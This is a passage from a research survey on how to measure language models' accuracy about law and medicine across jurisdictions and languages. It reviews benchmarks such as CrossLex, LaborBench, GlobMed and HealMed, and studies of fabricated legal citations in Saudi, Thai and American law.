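Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, also held the facts fixed, but used multiple-choice questions. They identified 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, across contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, they recorded each jurisdiction's rule and its supporting sources, then wrote seven variants of the facts. They produced 6,149 questions from the resulting 385 sets of facts.

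In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. In the simplest of three tasks, the model gives the outcome in one named jurisdiction. In the second, it chooses the correct option from several complete combinations of outcomes. In the third, it matches each jurisdiction to an outcome from a pool. The table shows the accuracy of four leading models.

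| Model | One jurisdiction | Choosing the combination | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

The near-perfect scores partly reflect how the researchers selected the questions. They kept a question only if three other models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, independently agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked it. This procedure removes doubtful questions, but also good questions about rules the models don't know. In a poorly represented jurisdiction, it could remove most of the evidence of a gap between jurisdictions. Epstein's criterion for dropping questions is safer. He excludes a question only if no model can answer it even when given the text of the relevant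 rule, and this excludes none in the current version.

Yang and colleagues interpret the low matching scores as a failure to keep legal systems apart, but GPT-5.6's results don't fit that interpretation well. It matched China's outcome 48 per cent of the time, California's 47 per cent and Germany's 51 per cent, and got all three right 44 per cent of the time. So it usually got everything right or everything wrong, whereas a model that had confused two of the systems would often still get the third right. The researchers also kept a question only if GPT-5.6's predecessor, GPT-5.5, agreed with the other two models on it. Difficulty with the format of the matching task may explain part of the drop.

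Some of the smaller models had a gap on the simplest task. Qwen3-8B scored 95 per cent on China, 90 per cent on California and 57 per cent on Germany, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored between 95 and 97 per cent on all three. Germany is rich and publishes a great deal of law, so thin coverage is not the obvious cause of Qwen3-8B's low score there. The German questions may be harder, or language may be a factor.

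These scores can't be compared with the 45 to 61 per cent hallucination rates in the three cities, because these models are about a year and a half newer and recognising the right outcome in a list is much easier than naming the provision and summarising it. When Yang and colleagues scored citations on the simplest task, the same four models got between 46 and 61 out of 100.

### One question for every American state

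Comparison is easier when a higher authority has already made different places address the same issues. American states run their own unemployment insurance, but within a federal scheme that requires each to cover a common minimum. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile tables of how the states differ. Hariri and Ho used these tables to build LaborBench, a benchmark that asks the same questions about each state. One template, with a blank for the state's name, asks whether claimants can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

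They tested models with and without retrieval on the yes-or-no questions. With retrieval, average scores ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. The scores are F1, which combines two shares: how many of the model's "yes" answers are right, and how many of the true "yes" answers it finds. F1 is a poor measure for comparing places, because it also depends on how often the right answer is "yes". Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, give a formula for this:

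F1 = 2*mp* ÷ (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance of answering a question correctly, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", and *m* is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 0.90 in a state where half the answers are "yes", but 0.64 in a state where a tenth are. Differences in *m* could explain some of the spread between Virginia and Arkansas, so plain accuracy would be a safer basis for comparison.

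Errors in the answer key can also look like a jurisdiction gap. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used LaborBench to test STARA, a statute search tool that some of them had helped to build. According to the key, STARA wrongly answered "yes" 181 times. The researchers read the statutes and found that 135 of these answers were correct and that the government's lawyers had missed the provisions. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 per cent. They checked only answers that the key had marked wrong, so the correction could hardly have lowered the score.

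The researchers found no omissions in Arizona or Kentucky but nine in Michigan, where the test had 31 questions. Under the original key, a system that answered every question correctly would have scored no more than 71 per cent in Michigan but could have scored 100 per cent in Arizona. It seems likely that the key for a thinly represented jurisdiction is less reliable when fewer experts are available to check it. If so, part of any gap in scores between jurisdictions will come from the key.

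LaborBench also shows that a question has to specify the place, whether expired rules count, and which kinds of sources count. Michigan's code still contains a method of calculating benefits for claims that began before October 2000, and the benchmark did not specify whether expired rules counted. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on looking for part-time work are in regulations or policy documents instead of statutes. The answer key included them, but STARA searched only statutes, so the benchmark counted STARA's answers as wrong.

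### Local exams and matching guidelines

Professional exams and other locally written questions avoid carrying one country's assumptions into another. They are the best way to find out whether a model knows the rules that matter to local practitioners, but they make it harder to compare places. *TW-LegalBench*, for example, draws on Taiwan's professional exams. Most are multiple choice, but those for judges, prosecutors and lawyers also include essays. In Thailand's bar exam, candidates write ten essays in each of four sessions and need roughly half marks to pass a session. According to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the Thai examiners do not calibrate their marking with one another beforehand. If a model scores 60 per cent in Taiwan and 50 per cent in Thailand, the Thai exam may be harder or its markers stricter.

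Human results on the same exam help show whether a model scored lower because the exam was harder or because the model is weaker on that country's law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), for example, includes candidates' essay scores from 2021 to 2024. If candidates in both countries average 55 per cent, the model's lower score on the Thai exam is better evidence that it is weaker on Thai law. Candidates also differ between countries, so this adjustment is still approximate.

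Medical questions can be matched more closely where two authorities have written guidelines on the same condition, or where one guideline has an American and an international edition. An evaluator can describe the same patient in both questions, name the guideline that applies in each, and ask only about points where the two differ. The questions are then equally long and technical. This works only where such pairs exist, and an international edition is not any particular country's local rule.

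### When there is no single right answer

Many medical questions have several defensible answers, and a benchmark that accepts only one will mark some good answers wrong. Professionals also disagree about whether answers should vary between languages. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people working in medicine, language technology and anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States. They asked whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt to the medical approaches of the culture that uses the language. About 80 per cent of the anthropologists preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65 per cent of those in Germany wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. Because the survey asked about language rather than location, a German doctor who wants one answer in every language may still agree that malaria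 patients in Honduras and Kenya need different drugs.

Some apparent disagreements disappear when the question is more specific. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes questions that ask for a clinical score without specifying the point in the patient's illness or which guideline to use. For instance, the same dose of methadone converts to different morphine equivalents under the CDC's older and newer guidance, and each answer is correct under its own edition.

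A larger study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This supports stating the place, date and patient's circumstances in every question, but doing so would not remove most disagreement, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

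Where experts still disagree, a majority vote is a weak answer key. Elangovan and colleagues compare this to tossing a biased coin. If each expert has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority, even a good expert should expect to score only 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five radiologists as the answer key and testing three others against it. The three averaged 95 per cent accuracy on findings where the five agreed almost completely, and 63 per cent where the five split three to two.

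This can create a false difference between places or hide a real one. If experts in one country agree more than those in another, a model as good as the local experts will score higher in the first. If experts in both countries are badly split, a model that is accurate on one country's practice but not the other's may score about the same in both. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) instead favours scoring a model against the spread of expert opinion. That suits a diagnosis better than a statutory deadline, where a model should get no credit for matching a lawyer's mistaken minority view.

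An answer key can accommodate all these cases if it records what kind of answer the local source supports:

| What the local source provides | What counts as correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | That rule | Australia's 21-day limit for unfair dismissal claims |
| Several accepted options | Any of them | WHO's six malaria combinations |
| A guideline that leaves the matter open | Saying that it gives no directive | Five of Epstein's immunisation questions |
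| No rule | Saying that none exists | A legal scenario that no written law covers |
| Divided expert opinion | Results reported by level of agreement | An X-ray on which radiologists split three to two |

Epstein tested the third kind with five immunisation questions on which the Australian guideline gives no directive. In 82 per cent of cases the models stated one anyway. A model that habitually replied "the guideline leaves this open" would score well on these questions, so Epstein paired each with a question on the same topic that has a definite answer. His answer key records the source of each answer, the sentence that supports it, the date he consulted it and the date the rule took effect. Software checks whether the sentence still appears in the source. One answer, on acute rheumatic fever, was nevertheless out of date, and Epstein corrected it in October 2026. He wrote all the answers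 himself, and nobody has independently reviewed them.

Accepting several answers creates one more difference between places, because it makes guessing easier. Suppose a multiple-choice question lists ten malaria treatments, of which one country accepts six and another accepts one. A random guess is right 60 per cent of the time in the first country and 10 per cent in the second. Epstein corrects for guessing with this formula:

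adjusted score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model that scored 80 per cent on such questions in the first country and 55 per cent in the second would have an adjusted score of 0.5 in both. The 25-point gap would come entirely from how many answers each country accepts.

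## Separating the place from the language

A Kenyan worker might ask about her dismissal in English or in Swahili. If a model gets the three-year limit on claims wrong in Swahili, the cause may be a gap in its knowledge of Kenyan law or a failure to interpret the question. Supplying the Employment Act can help only with the first problem, and improving the model's Swahili can help only with the second.

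A model's jurisdiction gap is how much its accuracy differs between places on comparable questions asked in the same language. Its language gap is how much its accuracy differs between languages on the same questions about the same place.

Many evaluations cannot separate the effect of jurisdiction from the effect of language. Comparing bar exams from Taiwan and the United States changes both the law and the language, while translating an American medical exam changes only the language, because the answer key still reflects American practice. Curran and colleagues deliberately used only law written in English, so their study measured only the gap between jurisdictions. They suspected that the gap would be larger for places with less widely used languages, but their design could not test this.

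### Two places and two languages

To measure both gaps, an evaluator needs at least two places and two languages, and has to ask about each place in each language. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| British law | 90% | 80% |
| Kenyan law | 70% | 65% |

The jurisdiction gap is the difference within a column: 20 points in English and 15 in Swahili. The language gap is the difference within a row: 10 points for British law and 5 for Kenyan law. A study that compared only British law in English with Kenyan law in Swahili would find a difference of 25 points, which is the sum of a jurisdiction gap and a language gap:

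90 − 65 = (90 − 70) + (70 − 65)

Without the other two cells, nobody could tell how much of the 25 points came from the jurisdiction and how much from the language, because either gap alone could produce the same total.

The jurisdiction gap in this example is five points larger in English than in Swahili, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Interactions matter to users because the best language to ask in may depend on the place. For instance, a model that learned a Saudi rule mainly from Arabic pages might recall it better in Arabic, even if its English is better overall. However, with equal numbers of independent answers in the four cells, the margin of error is twice as wide for the interaction as for the average jurisdiction gap, so an evaluator needs four times as many questions to measure the interaction as precisely.

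The evaluator still has to match the questions about the two places for difficulty. The evaluator also has to name the place in every question, because models treat the language of a question as a clue to the country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 per cent of replies to the English prompts described American rules, and 53.3 per cent of replies to the Chinese prompts described China's. Without that instruction, many replies stayed general or compared several countries, but the language had the same kind of effect. The pattern held for all seven models, four American and three Chinese.

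If an evaluator tested American law in both languages without naming the country, the model would answer many of the Chinese-language questions with Chinese law. The evaluator would then record a language gap even if the model knew American law equally well in both languages. The annotation guidelines for *Location Not Found* (2026) call for questions like these, which don't mention a place but whose answers may vary by place. Such questions are useful for studying what a model assumes, but not for separating the two gaps.

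### European and Saudi data protection law

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) applies the two-by-two design to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Both laws cover consent, data breaches and transfers abroad. The test has 60 questions on each law, each written in both Arabic and English.

| Type of question | Number per law | Example | Correct answer |
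|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | Which article of the Saudi law governs transfers abroad? | Article 29 |
| Yes or no | 18 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern notifying the regulator of a breach? | No, it governs data portability |
| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach? | None, because the deadline is in the regulations |

Half of the yes-or-no questions pair an article with the wrong subject to test whether the model will agree. Some of these questions cover rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not. Another covers Article 32 of the Saudi law, which a later decree repealed, so any description of its current content is fabricated.

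Alrajeh tested three models without search in July 2026. All three were free to use. The instructions were in the same language as the question and allowed the model to answer that no such article existed or that it was unsure. Software scored the answers.

| Share of answers correct | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, all questions | 89% | 91% | 93% |
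| Saudi law, all questions | 29% | 32% | 46% |
| English, both laws | 63% | 55% | 76% |
| Arabic, both laws | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| GDPR, direct questions only | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Saudi law, direct questions only | 13% | 7% | 40% |

The jurisdiction gap ranges from 47 to 60 points, while the language gap is between 5 and 11 points, and GPT-OSS did better in Arabic than in English. Nemotron gave only about 80 answers in each language, so the margin of error on its language gap is roughly 15 points either way. The results are strong evidence that the law mattered much more than the language, but the test could easily have missed a language gap of ten points.

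Alrajeh concludes that models fabricate Saudi citations in both Arabic and English and that asking in English does not help. But the study reports accuracy by law and by language separately, not for each of the four combinations, so readers cannot tell whether the effect of language depends on the law. If the four groups of answers were equal in size, GPT-OSS's figures would be consistent with accuracy on the Saudi law being anywhere from zero to about 36 points higher in Arabic than in English. A compliance officer in Riyadh who uses that model might therefore get considerably more accurate answers by asking in Arabic.

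#### Traps and wrong article numbers

On trap questions, the models correctly abstained 89 per cent of the time for the GDPR but only 50 per cent for the Saudi law. They fared worst when asked about deadlines that appear only in the Saudi regulations, naming an article of the law in six of nine replies. In two of four replies about the repealed Article 32, they described its content as if it were still in force. These last two samples are too small to give reliable rates.

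The yes-or-no questions suggest partial knowledge. Across both laws, the models accepted 19 per cent of the false pairings and recognised only 58 per cent of the true ones.

Of the 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. Where a correct Saudi article existed, 40 per cent of the wrong citations were within three articles of it, and the most common error was to be off by one. If the models had picked wrong articles at random from the 43 in the law, only about 14 per cent would have been that close. The models seem to have learned roughly where subjects appear in the law, but not the exact article numbers. They also overused certain articles, wrongly citing Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times and Article 7, on consent, 10 times.

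In 15 replies to traps about rights such as portability, objection and avoiding automated decisions, no model gave the article number from the better-known GDPR. The GDPR sets out those three rights in Articles 20, 21 and 22, and the Saudi law has articles with the same numbers on other subjects. With only 15 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. The count also covers only article numbers, so it wouldn't detect a model that described a European rule and attached a Saudi number to it.

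Each answer came with the model's own confidence estimate, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for fabricated citations. Hiding every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would have removed only 8 of the 90 fabrications. Alrajeh recommends checking every cited article against the official text instead.

#### How far the result can be trusted

Because of daily limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers. The questions ran in random order, so the missing answers should not bias the comparison between the two laws or the two languages, but Gemini's results are based on just 55 answers. One researcher checked the whole answer key. Paid models, or Gemini with its reasoning mode switched on, might have done better.

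The choice of laws is a bigger difficulty, because the GDPR and the Saudi law differ in more than coverage. The GDPR dates from 2016, while the Saudi law was passed in 2021 and changed in 2023, so a model may have learned an outdated version of the Saudi law. The Saudi law also leaves many deadlines to regulations, which makes some of the traps harder. Lawyers often cite GDPR provisions by number, so the test may favour the GDPR over a law that people usually discuss by subject. Adding a recent law from a well-covered place would help separate the effect of age from that of coverage.

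The languages, by contrast, may be too similar in how much text they have online. English and Arabic both have a great deal, so the study can't show what would happen in a language with very little.

### Medical questions in less widely used languages

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlobMed, a collection of more than 800,000 medical items in 20 languages, and tests 56 models on part of it in 12 of those languages. A language model translated the items from existing English and Spanish datasets, so the facts and correct answers stay the same in every language. The table shows accuracy on one of the six test sets, which comes from Spanish exams for specialist health posts.

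| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 87% | 80% | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 78% | 76% | 68% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 84% | 77% | 70% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 37% | 14% | 20% | 24% |

GPT-OSS did slightly better in Arabic than in English on Alrajeh's questions, but here it scored 35 points lower in Wolof, a language of Senegal, than in English. The drop varies widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only about ten points in Wolof, while the small Llama model did no better than guessing in three of the four African languages.

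Some of the loss may come from bad translations, since a model that fails on a garbled Wolof question might have answered a well-written one correctly. The researchers had experts rate 300 translated items in each of six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Wolof.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HealMed*, dealt with this problem by having two medical experts review every translated item. Their test has the same 1,000 items in nine languages, and most of the translations they started from were GlobMed's. On the multiple-choice and logic questions, 14 models lost the following amounts on average compared with English:

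| Language | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The experts' corrections to the Zulu translations changed scores by an average of 5.8 points, up or down. That is enough to distort a comparison between two models, but far too little to explain a loss of 29 points.

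The drop in accuracy for Thai, Swahili and Zulu varied widely between models. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in these languages than in the other six. Two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, had almost the same overall accuracy, but Gemma lost 9.7 points and Qwen lost 26.8. The three medical models still lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points despite their specialised training.

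*HealMed* also tested ten models on open-ended questions, with GPT-5.5 grading the answers. The share of poor answers (below 3 out of 5) rose from 10 per cent in English to 47 per cent in Swahili and 60 per cent in Zulu. Wrong terminology was the most common language fault. These grades are less secure than the multiple-choice scores, because the researchers compared GPT-5.5's grades with experts' only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese the two hardly agreed.

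Another recent study used a task that required very little stored knowledge. In *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance*, Jannah, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 640 short posts, written in the style of social media, in 12 languages. For each post, the model had to decide which of eight illnesses or symptoms the writer was reporting. Its F1 score was 0.81 in Japanese, 0.79 in English and 0.72 in Lao. F1 is a fair basis for comparison because the mix of right answers is identical in every language. Since the posts contain nearly all the information needed, the lower score in Lao suggests that the model understood Lao less well. Japanese may have had an advantage because the posts were first written in it.

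None of these tests can measure a jurisdiction gap, because a model could score equally well in English and Zulu without knowing anything about South Africa's treatment guidelines. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that language is only one part of the problem, and plan to add regional disease patterns and social context.

### When changing the language makes little difference

*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gap between languages on a difficult medical task. The researchers took 4,917 published cases of genetic disease and described each patient in ten languages: English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. GPT-4o listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Its first suggestion was correct in 19.9 per cent of cases in English and in 16.9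 to 20.6 per cent in the other languages. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, included the right diagnosis in its first ten suggestions less often in English than in any other language.

These percentages exclude cases in which GPT-4o gave no diagnosis, of which there were one in English and 247 in Japanese. Counting them as failures lowers the Japanese figure from 16.9 to 16.1 per cent, which widens the gap with English, but the gap is still not large.

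The descriptions were easier to understand than most patients' messages because software assembled them from standard medical terms, an average of 14 per patient, which experts had already translated. The prompts also told the models to name the diseases in English. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish instead, they found no consistent difference. The models may have seen some of the case reports in training, which could have raised the scores in every language.

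In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary infections. The chatbots were right 95.3 per cent of the time in English and 93.8 per cent in Chinese, and the difference was not statistically significant. The questions were too easy to reveal much, since hardly any model scored below 90 per cent in either language.

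### Why the findings differ

To answer correctly, a model has to understand the question, recall the relevant fact and express it. The rare-disease results suggest that a model can use the same stored knowledge in many languages. Most medical literature is in English, yet GPT-4o did about as well in Czech as in English. If it could use only what it had read in Czech, its accuracy in Czech should have been much lower. Once a model understands a language well, its accuracy depends mainly on whether it learned the fact at all, in whatever language.

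This would explain why Alrajeh's models did well on the GDPR and badly on the Saudi law. They understood both languages well enough to answer nearly all the direct GDPR questions, so what they lacked was knowledge of the Saudi law. GPT-OSS had trouble with the language instead. It could answer most of the Spanish exam questions in English, so it already had the knowledge it failed to use in Wolof.

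The studies also varied different factors. Alrajeh compared a famous law with an obscure one, but in two widely used languages. GlobMed and HealMed compared languages with very different amounts of text, but kept the medical content the same. Each study found large differences across the factor it varied widely.

Each of the ten languages in the rare-disease study makes up at least about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Models don't necessarily fail in languages with a smaller share. African languages together make up less than half a per cent of the non-English web text that Azime and colleagues examined, yet GPT-5 lost only about four points in Swahili on the Spanish exam. A language gap depends on the model as well as the amount of text, and the proprietary models in HealMed had small gaps even in languages where other models failed badly.

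The measured language gap also depends on how much of the exchange is in the language being tested. GlobMed's prompts were entirely in that language, whereas Chimirri and colleagues asked for answers in English. Jannah and colleagues wrote their instructions in English, after comparing several kinds of prompt and finding that detailed English instructions produced the least variation between languages. Tests conducted partly in English may therefore understate the difficulties of a person who uses only Lao.

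People who ask about a thinly represented jurisdiction in a language with little text online may face both problems at once, and none of these studies tested that combination. An evaluator could test it by asking about French and Senegalese law in both French and Wolof. But a model that already fails on most Senegalese questions in French has little accuracy left to lose in Wolof, so the language gap would look small. Alrajeh's data have the same problem, because GPT-OSS scored 7 per cent on direct questions about the Saudi law. The test should therefore include enough questions about Senegalese law which models usually answer correctly in French. If a model answers those correctly in French and wrongly in Wolof, the language is the likely cause.

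## Invented cases, articles and guidelines

A citation lets readers check an answer, but only if the source is real and supports the claim. Invented sources and real ones that do not support the claim both count as fabricated authority. Two failures that belong with these are citing a source that a later one has replaced and treating a source as more authoritative than it is. In both cases the source is real and the quotation may be accurate, but the answer wrongly implies that the source is current or binding.

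| Failure | Invented example | What an evaluator needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Section 212 of an act with 93 sections | A complete register of the place's laws, judgments or guidelines |
| The source is real but the content is wrong | A tenancy judgment cited for a rule on dismissal | The text of the cited source |
| The source is repealed or superseded | A malaria guideline that the ministry has replaced | A dated history of amendments and repeals |
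| The source has the wrong rank | A dissenting judge's view given as the court's ruling | Knowledge of how the local system ranks its sources |

### What each check requires

Proving that a cited source does not exist requires a complete register of real ones. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had such a register for Thai statutes, containing every dated version of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws, so software could look up each citation. The paper excluded citations to ministerial regulations and to any royal decree missing from the collection, because these might be real. This exclusion is large, since the Thai government has issued 4,440 ministerial regulations since 2002, compared with 1,031 acts passed by parliament.

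In a country without a complete online collection of its legal texts, an evaluator who cannot find a ministerial order won't know whether the model invented it or the government never put it online. It is safer to count these citations separately as unverified, because treating them as fabricated would make a model look worse than it is on poorly documented jurisdictions.

Wrong content is easier to check, because the evaluator needs only the cited source and someone who can understand it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether software can do this checking, mostly on excerpts from American appeal briefs. They planted five kinds of error: cases that do not exist, case names that do not match the reference, wrong page numbers, misquotations, and real cases cited for something they do not support. GPT-5 with search tools found 84 per cent of the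 errors but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. Some failures occurred because it had no access to official page numbers. Its F1 score of 0.55 implies that about six in ten of its warnings were counted as false alarms, although a few of these pointed to real mistakes in the original briefs.

Legal sources can go out of date without an express repeal. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models on seven ways one legal text can affect another. One is implied repeal, where a later text replaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it, often by setting a new threshold or tax bracket. A list of repealed laws would not include the earlier text, so a lawyer has to compare the two.

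The material that models learn from also contains a lot of outdated law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that half cite law that has since changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) raises the possibility that a large body of old judgments could outweigh a newer statute even if the statute was in the training data, and gives India's 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act as an example. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that models learn frequently repeated statements best.

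Checking section numbers does not reveal which version of a law a model relied on. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the sections a Thai court had applied, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand today. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, using today's text lowered the answers' marks by 0.45 out of 10 and the score for citing the right sections by 0.04 out of 1. These drops are about equal relative to their scales, although the researchers conclude that citation scores miss the problem. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they reviewed, from 19 jurisdictions, grades models on whether they use the right version of the law.

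A source's authority depends on the local legal or medical system. A judgment loses its force if a higher court overrules it. American lawyers use commercial services to look up how later courts have treated a case, but many countries have nothing similar. In medicine, a specialist society's position paper may look like a national guideline but often rests on a less rigorous review of the evidence.

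### Judging citations by legal warrant

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a single test, called legal warrant, that covers all four failures. A claim has warrant if the cited source exists, supports the claim, applies in the jurisdiction and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. Evaluators would apply the test to each claim that could change what the user does, such as a deadline or a right to compensation.

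Suppose a person has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model's answer is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real, concerns appeals in civil cases and sets a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the cited rule does not support the answer. The answer would still pass a check that the source exists and is relevant.

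The evaluator labels how well each source supports its claim. A source may support the claim directly, by inference or in part, or it may contradict the claim, not address it or be out of scope. Another label covers cases where the law is unsettled. A separate score covers how the model handles missing information. When the user's jurisdiction is unknown, the model should explain the general procedure and ask where the user is. Refusing to answer would avoid false claims but withhold help that the model could safely give.

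Taranukhin and Shwartz insist that evaluators use each legal system's own ranking of sources. American lawyers distinguish controlling from persuasive cases, and a court's ruling from its passing remarks. Those labels don't suit civil-law countries, where code articles, regulations, constitutional decisions and scholarly commentary have different degrees of force. A comparison between countries should therefore measure how well a model follows each country's ranking. In Britain, for example, a trade union notice about the new dismissal deadline has no legal force, even if it is accurate.

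There is little evidence for the proposal so far. The authors wrote 18 answers to six questions themselves and labelled 42 pairs of claims and sources. The exercise shows that the labels can distinguish a citation that supports the answer from one that is only real and relevant, but not how often models give the second kind. The authors say the case for warrant would weaken if it rarely changed the results of existing tests.

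Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, plus the work of assembling the sources. They also warn that if the stored sources omit a valid authority, a correct citation to it will be marked as unsupported. Both problems are likely to be worse in thinly represented jurisdictions with few lawyers and incomplete official records.

### Uneven knowledge of American case law

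Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of legal hallucination in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and used them to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Some of the 14 tasks were simple, such as naming the court or the judge who wrote the opinion, while others required stating the central holding, the legal principle that the case established.

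The researchers had an answer key for nine tasks. For the other five, they asked the same question twice and counted contradictions between the replies. A contradiction means at least one reply is wrong, but this method misses errors when the replies are consistent, so it gives only a minimum error rate. On questions with an answer key, GPT-4 was wrong 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88 per cent of the time.

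Errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, where federal cases usually begin. When asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 made no errors on Supreme Court cases, but was wrong 49 per cent of the time on appeals court cases and 83 per cent of the time on district court cases. Part of this pattern comes from the questions, because the references in them revealed the level of the court. That left one possible answer for Supreme Court cases, 13 for appeals court cases and 94 for district court cases.

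Declined answers also complicate the comparison, because Dahl and colleagues did not count them as errors. When asked for a quotation without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had an error rate of 31 per cent for the Supreme Court and 0.1 per cent for the appeals courts. It probably declined to quote from the appeals courts' opinions, since it is unlikely that it could quote them almost perfectly. When the prompt included three examples, the rates were 85 and 64 per cent.

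The appeals courts allow a fairer comparison between places, because each covers its own region or subject and the questions were the same. Models did best on the courts covering California, New York, Pennsylvania and New England, and tended to do worse on those in the middle of the country. A court's reputation is an unreliable guide to how accurately models answer questions about its decisions, since they did worst of all on the court for Washington, D.C., which lawyers usually consider the most influential.

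Error rates varied with prominence even among Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by how central they were in the network of citations between judgments. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Models did worst on the oldest and newest cases and best on those from 1953 to 1969. American case law is in English, largely digitised and heavily discussed, yet the models' accuracy was concentrated in the most famous cases.

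The models also accepted false premises, as they later did in the tests of Saudi law. When asked what year a court had overruled a case that had never been overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53 per cent of the time and PaLM 2 did so every time.

Later models invent far fewer American cases, but progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that did not exist or had the wrong case name fell from about 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. The obscurity of the cited cases does not alone explain the rise, because the GPT-4o versions cited the least famous cases and still had the lowest error rate.

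### Invented and misused provisions in Thailand and Colombia

Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked 33 models to decide 500 disputes from Thai courts and cite the sections of law they relied on. When the models answered from memory, between zero and 53 per cent of the sections they cited did not exist, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a much smaller open model, invented the highest share. About four in five of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest named a real law but a section it does not contain.

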